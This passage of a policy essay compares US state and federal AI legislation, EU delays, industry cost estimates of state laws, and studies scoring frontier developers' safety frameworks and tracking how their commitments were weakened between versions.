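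| Colorado, 2026 law | The applicant can demand an explanation, correction of errors and, within limits, human review | Nothing |
| Connecticut SB 5 | The employer gives notice before the decision and cannot blame the tool | Protection for the developer's employees who report the danger |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | The developer publishes and follows a safety framework, and reports certain incidents |

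Under Colorado's new law, the applicant would learn that a tool had scored her and what data it used. Her right to correct errors would not help much, because the data on her age and work history is probably accurate and the law does not require the employer to correct a score or prediction. A human reviewer might notice that she was well qualified and reverse the decision.

The reviewer would still be looking at one application, but the bias would show up in a comparison of hundreds of scores by age, which the 2026 law does not require. Colorado dropped impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination, the duties most likely to uncover the problem. Connecticut does not require a comparison either, but employers there have a reason to make one, since good testing may help them in court.

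The applicant could sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, which the new act leaves intact. If she won, the court would divide the fault between the employer and the software company, but the software company would be liable only if the employer had used the tool as intended. Neither could use a contract to shift its share of the liability to the other. Without that rule, a large software company might shift all the liability to its customers.

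The frontier developer would probably have no duties in her case. Colorado's law covers the maker of a component only if the maker designed, marketed or otherwise intended it for such decisions, and exempts a maker who did not know that somebody had built the component into a hiring tool. The law would cover a frontier developer that sells its model specifically for screening job applicants. In Europe, the developer of a general-purpose model must at least give technical documentation to companies that build on it.

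Colorado's two laws do not cover the danger in the pathogen case, because both concern decisions about individuals. Connecticut covers it only through whistleblower rules. By January 2027, a large frontier developer must have an anonymous channel through which employees who work on catastrophic risk can report a danger, and it must share the reports with its directors every quarter. The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These rules do not require the developer to test or secure the model.

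California's SB 53 deals with the danger more directly but also has a gap. If the police arrested the person before anybody came to harm, the developer would generally not have to report the case as a critical safety incident, though it would have to follow whatever its framework said about such misuse. The June federal draft would have given the developer more duties here, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. The 58-year-old would still not have learned from any of these why she did not get an interview.

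A job applicant needs information that the employer has, while only a model's developer can do much to keep the model from producing a pathogen design. A legislature that wants to prevent both harms has to write both kinds of rule, as the EU did.

### Why Colorado and the EU retreated

Broad rules have had a poor record so far. Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. The legislature replaced it in May 2026 after two years and three legislative sessions of attempts to amend it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In the EU, an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

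Critics of the 2024 Colorado law say its duties were unworkable. Governor Jared Polis had concerns when he signed it and asked for revisions before it took effect, according to the National Law Review (2026). A bipartisan committee later recommended the changes that became the new law, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The Senate passed the new law 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement.

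Lobbying alone can't easily explain so many votes, including those of people who wanted the original law. But the votes show that legislators expected the duties to be too heavy, not whether they were right. No company ever had to complete an impact assessment under the Colorado law, so nobody knows what the assessments would have cost or how much discrimination companies would have found.

Supporters of broad rules put more weight on pressure from industry and from Washington. The timing in Colorado fits their account. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and that a judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Legislators introduced the replacement four days later and finished it on 12 May, before the old law was due to take effect on 30 June. Goodwin also mentions the Trump administration's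 efforts to displace state AI laws as background.

Yet Colorado's legislators had been trying to rewrite the law long before the court order, so the lawsuit probably explains why they succeeded in two weeks that May better than why they wanted to. Replacing the law did not necessarily end the dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's challenge could also delay the new law.

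The third explanation, missing technical standards, applies mainly to Europe. The AI Act requires developers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to manage bias, but leaves the details to technical standards, which European standards bodies failed to finish on time. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that companies could not reasonably comply without the standards. This would justify a postponement, and the EU postponed the duties rather than repealing them. Industry pressure may also have played a part, since companies that disliked the duties had good reason to point to the missing standards.

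Missing standards are a weaker explanation in Colorado, where the 2024 law let companies rely on risk-management guidance that the federal standards agency had already published. But that guidance describes how to organise the work and doesn't set a maximum level of bias for hiring tools. A company could have followed it and still been unsure whether it had taken enough care.

Colorado's legislators kept the duties that are easiest to check. An official can tell whether an employer posted a notice or answered a request within thirty days, but it is much harder to decide whether the employer took reasonable care to prevent discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law eliminates that duty. California's legislators also dropped outside audits from SB 53, a narrower law, and left developers to describe their own methods. Legislators have dropped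 demanding duties from narrow laws as well as broad ones, so Colorado's repeal is weak evidence that breadth was the problem.

### One law or two

In 2024, Anthropic worried that unrelated paperwork would discredit catastrophic-risk rules. That worry is also an argument against combined laws. If a single law covers both pathogens and hiring tools, every employer and software company that dislikes the hiring rules has a reason to oppose the whole law. Even if it passes, a lawsuit or repeal aimed at the hiring rules could also eliminate the rules on pathogens.

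Trahan described a similar division of work when she defended the June draft in an interview with Hendrix (*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Congress would deal with frontier model development, and states would keep full authority over the models' use in hiring, housing, health care and credit. She said the draft focused on catastrophic risks and near-term effects on workers and was not meant to be the only AI law.

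Experience with combined laws is mixed. The EU put its rules for general-purpose models and its high-risk rules in the same act. When the high-risk rules ran into difficulty, it postponed them and kept the rules for general-purpose models. Connecticut passed its rules on chatbots, hiring, layoffs and frontier developers together, but its frontier provisions are much more limited than California's, which may have made them easy for legislators to accept. Neither case shows that a combined law must fail, though nobody in the United States has yet passed one with strong rules for both frontier developers and particular uses of AI.

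Supporters of broad rules reply that a legislature can pass two laws, as California has done. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, while the state's consumer privacy law covers employment decisions, according to Holland & Knight. Other California statutes protect people against unauthorized AI replicas, require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and require watermarks on AI-generated content. Because the laws are separate, an employer who objects to the privacy rules has no reason to oppose SB 53.

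Demand Progress also argued against bundling in a June letter to Congress. The signatories thought the draft's transparency and audit provisions were worth having, and told Congress to pass them on their own merits, without the ban on state laws. Anthropic's concern was different, in that it didn't want catastrophic-risk rules to be combined with unrelated burdens.

If frontier safety and AI in hiring are left to separate laws, job applicants are protected only if legislators also pass the hiring law. California's legislature has passed many AI laws, so leaving hiring out of SB 53 did applicants little harm. But Congress might not return to AI for years after passing a frontier act. That delay matters less while states can pass their own laws, which is why the groups that want broad rules spent so much of their effort in 2026 defending state authority.

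They also doubt that legislators can separate the two subjects as neatly as Trahan suggested. Demand Progress argues that training is "the only way" to keep a model from dangerous behaviour, so companies could challenge almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour as a rule about development. It cites a California bill that would have restricted AI systems posing certain risks to children. Critics of that bill complained that companies would have to change how they train their models. Demand Progress adds that a company needn't win such a case, because a state attorney general with a small budget may give up before a long lawsuit begins.

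The argument is convincing for chatbots and weapons, where the harm lies in what the model produces, although the developer is not the only one who can prevent that harm. An operator can also filter a chatbot's answers or refuse to offer it to children, and Connecticut's law puts its duties on the operator, not on a company that only supplies the model. The argument is much weaker for hiring, because an employer can post a notice, explain a rejection and have a person review the decision without anyone retraining a model.

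The June draft tried to address the worry by expressly preserving civil rights laws, consumer protection laws, and any state law about what happens after a model is released. Its sponsors narrowed the ban on state laws before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Capitol Releases. A hiring law like Colorado's would be fairly safe under the Act, but a state that required audits of the models behind children's chatbots would have more reason to expect a lawsuit, because the ban still covers audits.

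## Competitiveness and the case for one national standard

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want Congress to block far more state laws than the FRONTIER Act would. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under it, states could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House considers an interstate matter that affects foreign policy and national security. They could not penalise a developer when someone else used its model to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Employers could cite this last rule to challenge hiring laws like Colorado's.

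States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own agencies' use of AI.

The White House also told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields, and industry would lead the development of standards. The framework proposes some new duties, mostly to protect children, such as age checks on services that minors are likely to use. Its only proposal on frontier models is that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand them and plan for any dangers. It doesn't propose that developers publish a safety framework, report incidents or hire an auditor.

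Supporters of one national standard make four arguments: American companies may lose ground to China, compliance costs money, state rules may conflict, and large companies can absorb costs that small ones can't. Each argument needs different evidence, and not all of them support a light standard. A strict national law could satisfy a company that mainly objects to conflicting rules, but not one that mainly objects to the cost.

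### Losing ground to China

The main argument about China is that weeks spent on reports and audits delay a developer's next model and give Chinese rivals that much more time. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), a coalition of organisations told members of Congress that growing regulatory fragmentation threatened national security. A second argument concerns safety. American law does not bind developers in China, so if they build the most capable models, SB 53 and similar laws will not cover those models.

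An opinion piece on the New York State Senate's website, *Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, argues that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up anyway. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation must stop progress. It doesn't show that regulation has no effect on progress, because a country that is behind can copy the leader and may catch up despite its rules.

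Comparing the best American and Chinese models does not establish how SB 53 affects American competitiveness. Test scores measure the gap between two models on certain tasks on a certain date. That gap can change because of the law, but also because one side gets more chips, spends more money or copies the other's methods. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would need to know how the gap would have changed without it. The large American developers all came under the law at about the same time, so there is no similar group of American companies to compare them with.

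Events in 2026 give some indirect evidence about how SB 53 affects competitiveness. With the law in force, Anthropic released Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6. In the best-documented interruption, a June order from the federal Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. One year is too short to rule out slower effects, such as investors moving their money elsewhere.

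Access to chips probably affects the AI race with China more than safety reporting rules do. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted shipments to China of the H200, the chip at the centre of the dispute. The administration was ready to allow those sales, yet it opposed a reporting law in Utah for fear of burdening American developers. This doesn't refute the argument about China, but it suggests that state disclosure laws are a small part of the problem.

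According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said competition with China was the argument he heard against safety rules. But he planned a bill to let American AI companies and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures and tests. If both countries adopted similar precautions, neither would lose much time to the other, though each would need some way to verify the other's compliance.

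### What compliance costs

Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) estimated the economic cost of state AI laws by extending a study of Colorado's 2024 law to the whole country. They estimated that the country could lose 92,000 jobs if such rules slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%. If the rules also lowered productivity by 1%, as the Colorado study had projected, the loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of output by 2030.

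The range is wide because the result depends on what the model assumes about investment and productivity. Nobody observed either effect, since Colorado repealed the law before it came into force. The Chamber's survey also relies on prediction. A third of small businesses said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California, but people often predict their own behaviour badly, especially under rules they haven't had to follow.

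Crenshaw and Richards also cite an annual cost of nearly $16,000 for a small business in California. That figure covers the state privacy agency's rules on algorithms together with new privacy and cybersecurity requirements. They give a local coffee shop as an example of a business that might hesitate to use AI. A broad law on the use of AI could cover a coffee shop, but a law limited to developers that train models with 10^26 operations would not.

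There seems to be no independent estimate of what it costs a company to comply with SB 53 or the EU code. The New York opinion piece complains that opponents of regulation "don't even bother to estimate" the cost.

The largest developers were already writing most of the documents that SB 53 requires. If the extra staff, legal advice and record-keeping cost $10 million a year, which is only a guess, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer just above California's $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. The European code could cost more because it often requires outside testing. A delayed release could cost far more than the testing, but SB 53 imposes no waiting period.

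### How CCIA reached $600 billion

The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) gives a much larger figure. It claims that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. CFO Dive describes the association as lobbying for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

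The smaller part, $39 billion, would come from cheaper contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion over the decade on consultants, accountants and other professional contractors. Its own research found that AI made workers who used it 15% more productive. CCIA assumed that a single national rule would raise contractors' use of AI by 20%. It multiplied the two figures to get a 3% productivity gain, which it applied to the $1.3 trillion.

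CCIA gives no evidence for the 20%. Its calculation is also correct only if an extra fifth of all the contractors' staff start using AI. If 30% already use it and that share grows by a fifth, to 36%, the gain is 0.9% and the saving falls to about $12 billion.

The other $561 billion is tax revenue. CCIA started from a projection that AI would make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. It spread this gain over ten years, with extra output reaching $659 billion in the final year, and assumed that the government would collect 17.3% of that output in taxes.

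The projection comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) estimated that generative AI could substantially affect work worth 40% of the economy, and that companies would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of that work. He assumed labour cost savings of 25% at first, rising to 40%, and adoption at a pace similar to that of earlier technologies. He compared the result with an economy without generative AI and did not include state laws in the calculation.

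CCIA nevertheless credited the whole 1.5% to preemption. Its table compares a baseline economy with a larger one "With Federal Preemption of State AI Regs", and the difference is all of Arnon's gain. That is right only if state laws would otherwise keep generative AI from adding anything to output before 2036. In its text, CCIA makes the weaker claim that state laws would push "most" of the benefits past the ten-year window, but it offers no measurement for this either. If state laws reduced the gain by a tenth, preemption would bring in about $56 billion in revenue, and if they reduced it by a hundredth, less than $6 billion.

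Arnon also gave a "very preliminary" estimate that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. CCIA expects more money from removing state laws than Arnon expected the Treasury to gain from AI altogether, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because a deficit depends on spending as well as revenue.

CCIA's estimate had also more than doubled in six months. In May, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the savings at up to $269 billion. CCIA assumed then that AI would speed up growth by 0.4 percentage points a year, but counted the same extra $120 billion of output every year. In November it used a lower estimate of AI's benefits but let the gains build up from year to year. The total rose because CCIA changed how it added up the benefits, not because it had new information about state laws.

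CCIA describes plausible ways state laws could slow adoption. Suppliers may spend time on state-specific contract terms instead of new features, and a lawsuit in one large state may make insurers wary everywhere. These effects could cost some money, but the $600 billion figure does not measure them.

### Conflicting rules

In 2025, CCIA counted 1,134 state bills to regulate AI and 131 that became law, in 40 states. It warned that every state might pass two or three more each year, each conflicting with another state's laws. A developer might then have to build different versions of a product, or leave one state to comply with another's laws. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* likewise describes a growing patchwork of "confusing, contradictory, and costly" laws.

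States are active, but the count doesn't show that their laws conflict. A company can comply with both one state's law on deepfakes and another's on hiring. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of conflict on a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, which Keith reported. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information needed to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently, making it hard for developers to tell which laws applied to them.

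State frontier laws differ without conflicting in this way. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, so a developer that meets New York's also meets California's. It still has to send reports to two agencies and check two definitions. Three such laws are an annoyance, but thirty could be a serious burden, particularly if each state required its own audit.

Schruers said that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption in itself. Alan Butler of EPIC thought his proposal to match the strongest state protections would also provide one, with courts resolving direct clashes under the ordinary rule that federal law prevails. The two disagree more about how strict a national standard should be than about whether it would be useful, and the argument about conflicting rules doesn't help to decide how strict to make it.

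### Who can afford to comply

Complying with a law has fixed costs. A company with fifty employees needs much the same legal advice on a new reporting rule as one with fifty thousand, but has far less revenue to pay for it. Rules meant to restrain the largest companies can therefore protect them from competitors. Schruers argued on the panel that inconsistent requirements would burden smaller businesses most and might lead some services to leave certain states. The New York opinion piece partly concedes this point by calling the cost of regulation "trivial for trillion dollar companies".

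This argument is strongest against broad rules, which can apply to a small software company or a shop that uses a hiring tool. It is weaker against frontier laws, which exempt small developers from most or all of their duties. It is also slightly awkward for CCIA, whose members include some of the largest incumbents. If state laws shielded those incumbents from competition, the incumbents would have a reason to welcome the laws. They may still oppose them sincerely, because they would be among the first to pay compliance costs, even if those costs hurt their rivals more.

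### Dean Ball's bargain

In 2025, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposed a compromise in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. His draft law would temporarily exempt companies from certain state laws in exchange for two permanent federal disclosure requirements.

The first duty would apply to frontier developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. They would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks, much as SB 53 requires. The second would apply to developers of language models with many monthly users. They would have to publish a "model specification", a document describing how they want the model to behave, how they train it to do so, and any biases or limits they have built in. An annex would describe how developers identify children and what they change for those users.

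Ball chose different thresholds because the two kinds of danger arise in different companies. A firm that makes popular companion chatbots may spend little on research but have millions of users, some of them children. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has built a system far beyond human ability. It therefore has no public product to write a specification for, but the public still has an interest in how it handles the risks.

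In return, for three years states could not pass new laws that target AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still decide how schools or therapists use AI. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would continue to apply.

Ball relies on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, to compensate people for harm. Federal law has long protected online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post, but Ball argues that AI companies have no such protection, so someone injured by a chatbot can already sue its developer. He therefore sees no need for new liability laws in the next few years. He also thinks detailed government rules on how to reduce frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved.

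Courts don't have to predict what will go wrong, which is an advantage when the technology changes quickly. But they act only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it. A rejected job applicant may never learn enough to sue. The damages from a catastrophe that kills thousands of people could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the developer less than the harm warrants.

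Ball's plan may also conflict with the White House framework. If states may not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of a model, developers could argue that state courts may not award damages for it either. If that argument succeeded, it would remove some of the liability on which Ball relies. His plan, like the framework, has no outside check on what developers publish.

### The voluntary alternative

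The administration has preferred to ask companies to cooperate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, a few days before the Great American AI Act appeared on 4 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that, under the order, the government asks some companies for 30 days to review a model before release. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

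One clear advantage of an early review over the state laws is that officials can see a dangerous model before the public can use it. But a developer that waits thirty days while its rival doesn't loses a month, which is the same problem described in the argument about China. In terms of delay, the order burdens a company more than SB 53, which doesn't make anyone wait. A binding rule would at least delay competitors equally.

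Companies can also break voluntary promises without penalty, as some signatories of the Seoul commitments did. The voluntary order did not keep the government from using compulsion, either. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models less than two weeks after Trump signed the order.

### Three attempts to override the states

The administration and its allies have tried several times to displace state laws. Senator Ted Cruz first put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the moratorium, blames the defeat on serious drafting flaws. Cruz's staff had to fit the proposal to the special rules for budget bills, and their vague wording reached further than they claimed in public. The vote therefore shows that senators rejected a long ban with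 no federal rules to replace the state ones, but it is weaker evidence of how they would view a short or narrow ban. A second attempt, through the yearly defence bill, also failed, according to the National Law Review.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He also ordered the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national AI policy and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

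An order like this can pressure states, but it cannot repeal their laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Butler has made this objection to each executive attempt. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no such authority. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before a court decided the suits challenging that law, including one from the Justice Department, so nobody yet knows whether the administration's legal theory would succeed.

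Pressure worked better in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the state's House of Representatives, proposed HB 286, which used the same thresholds as California's law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

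HB 286 passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, though primary voters weigh many issues.

Utah's bill copied California's thresholds and reporting deadline, so it would have added little inconsistency between state laws. If inconsistency had been the White House's main concern, it could have asked Fiefia to remove the parts that differed, such as the child protection plan. Instead, it called the whole bill unfixable, which suggests that it objected to states regulating frontier developers at all. It stated that objection openly in its framework a month later.

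### The FRONTIER Act and the move to a floor

The June draft of the Great American AI Act included a three-year ban on state laws that would have lapsed unless Congress renewed it. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the ban would have covered California's law on training-data summaries and parts of its watermarking law. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the ban. In *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

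The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has a narrower ban on state laws. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the sponsors matched the ban to the subjects the Act itself regulates: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. States could still protect minors, regulate deployers and decide how their own agencies use AI. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk, and state whistleblower protections probably would too, because they aren't among the subjects the ban covers.

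The ban in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives is broader than this summary suggests. It has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft, and it protects every company that builds or owns an AI model, while the Act's duties apply only to developers above 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require a smaller developer to disclose catastrophic risks, even though federal law would not require it to do so either. If a smaller developer's model turned out to be dangerous, states would have to wait for Congress to act.

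The word "new" is also unclear. It might exempt laws that states passed before the Act, such as SB 53, or it might cover any duty that the Act doesn't contain. Companies and states would probably ask a court to decide.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed replacing this clause with floor preemption. If her revised bill keeps its 72-hour deadline for reporting most incidents, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. The clause as introduced would probably override both state deadlines.

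A federal floor would guarantee a minimum everywhere, but companies would still have to follow stricter rules in some states. It would also lead to disputes about what counts as stricter. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only when someone has died, while the federal law allows three days but also covers stolen model weights. Each law is stricter in one respect, so someone would have to decide how much of the state's rule still applies.

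Trahan's other changes would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan might proceed without him.

She will have more allies in January, because Democrats won at least 259 House seats in the November elections, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a federal floor in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more states. More states may pass their own laws, which would strengthen the industry's complaint about a patchwork while Congress becomes less willing to act on it.

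None of the three speakers at the 1 December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement, Butler did not expect a bill to become law that soon, and Fiefia had no confidence that Congress could pass one. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Utah would probably lose his bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports but could keep its rules for children's chatbots. Under Trahan's floor, Utah could also keep any safety duties stricter than the federal ones.

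## Whether company policies are firm enough to copy

Trahan and Obernolte disagree about state laws, but both would have large developers write their own safety frameworks, as California does. A company policy is a good model for these frameworks if it is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has followed it, and the company still follows it when doing so becomes expensive.

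### What the policies leave vague

In October 2023 the UK government published 27 recommended practices for scaling policies. In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the think tank IAPS compared Anthropic's first policy with the seven practices they thought most important for preventing catastrophes. They picked Anthropic's because it was the original scaling policy and an earlier review had rated the company best on this subject.

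They wanted other companies to copy Anthropic's commitment to pause when it could not make a model safe, but they criticized its thresholds most. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model would reach level 4, the highest it had sketched, if the risk of misuse from AI in a field such as biology matched the risk that already existed without AI. Researchers had estimated the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1 in 100 per year. In other industries, the highest risk that governments and trade bodies tolerate for an accident killing at least 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. Level 4 would therefore have started at a risk 100 times greater than the loosest of those limits.

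The comparison makes Anthropic look laxer than it was, because its threshold described the risk before safeguards, and a model would have triggered the level 3 safeguards well before that point. But a threshold set relative to existing risk also lets a company choose whichever estimate of that risk suits it, because estimates vary. Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggested fixed numbers instead, but called them very early recommendations and thought a government or industry body should eventually set the standard.

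A fixed number would still be hard to apply. One of Anthropic's tests at the time measured whether a model could complete half of a set of tasks at least one time in ten. The IAPS researchers themselves pointed out that such a result is difficult to translate into a level of risk to society.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve company policies available by late 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team worked at SaferAI and included its founder, Siméon Campos, whose criticism of scaling policies dates from 2023. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for a policy that did not mention the subject, to 100%, and a firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

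Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
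| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

At Bletchley, Amodei hoped that governments would build rules from the best parts of each company's policy. The policies offer plenty of governance measures to copy. G42 has a board of senior staff for AI risk, OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews test results, and Anthropic lets employees report violations anonymously. There is much less to copy on setting limits. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it considered the risk unacceptable. No company specified both severity and likelihood, or set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping 99% of attempted jailbreaks.

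Measures against loss of control were among the weakest parts, with a median of 6%. Hardly any company described a way to look for dangers not already on its list, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Promises to stop were also loose. Four companies tied for the highest score on this criterion, 50%. One of them, xAI, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". A regulator would struggle to prove that xAI had broken that promise. OpenAI committed more firmly to halting development at its Critical level, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.

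These scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careless company can score higher than a cautious one that writes little down. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. They also gave credit for any threshold, even one too high to catch anything. Other raters ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI had helped to write G42's policy, which came third.

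Even so, readers can easily check the gaps in the policies themselves, and the gaps matter more for some laws than for others. Under SB 53, a vague policy can become a vague legal duty. A legislature could instead set its own minimum for each subject a framework must cover. The low scores would then be a reason to look beyond company policies when setting those minimums, at least for risk limits and loss of control.

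### How commitments changed between versions

Zhu studied whether companies retain their commitments when they revise their policies. Of the twelve developers with a policy, seven had published at least two labelled versions by September 2026. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracking each commitment from the earlier text to the later one and noting any new commitments. This produced 710 entries.

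A change counted as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what had to happen next. Replacing "we will" with "we may" would count, but moving a sentence to another section would not.

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the new threshold was acceleration from "historical rates".

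The 75% is a share of the material changes to existing commitments. It counts each change equally, whether it concerns a promise to pause or the timing of an internal review, so it doesn't measure how much weaker the policies became overall. Some changes made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, and Zhu counted those as weakenings. Without them, the share falls to 70%. The figure also leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If they are included, slightly less than half of all material changes were weakenings. The safest conclusion is that companies tend to loosen their existing promises when they revise them, even if they add others.

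Zhu then asked whether a reader could learn about these changes from the company's own account, such as a changelog or announcement. Suppose a company starts testing its models every six months instead of every three, makes outside audits optional, and drops a promise to pause. Its changelog reads: "We now test every six months instead of every three. We have updated our approach to audits."

A reader would learn about the first change from the changelog. The changelog mentions audits but not that the company weakened the commitment, so Zhu would call that change partially announced. It omits the dropped pause. Zhu's strict measure counts both the audit and pause changes as silent, or two out of three (67%). The lenient measure counts only the pause, or one out of three (33%).

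The real figures are close to these. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64% were silent on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. Microsoft, for instance, went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence". OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Its next version left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

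Companies described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. They left out both kinds of change about equally often, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent on the lenient measure. On the strict measure, which also counts changes mentioned only vaguely, the figures were 70% and 52%. Zhu does not conclude that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what is new.

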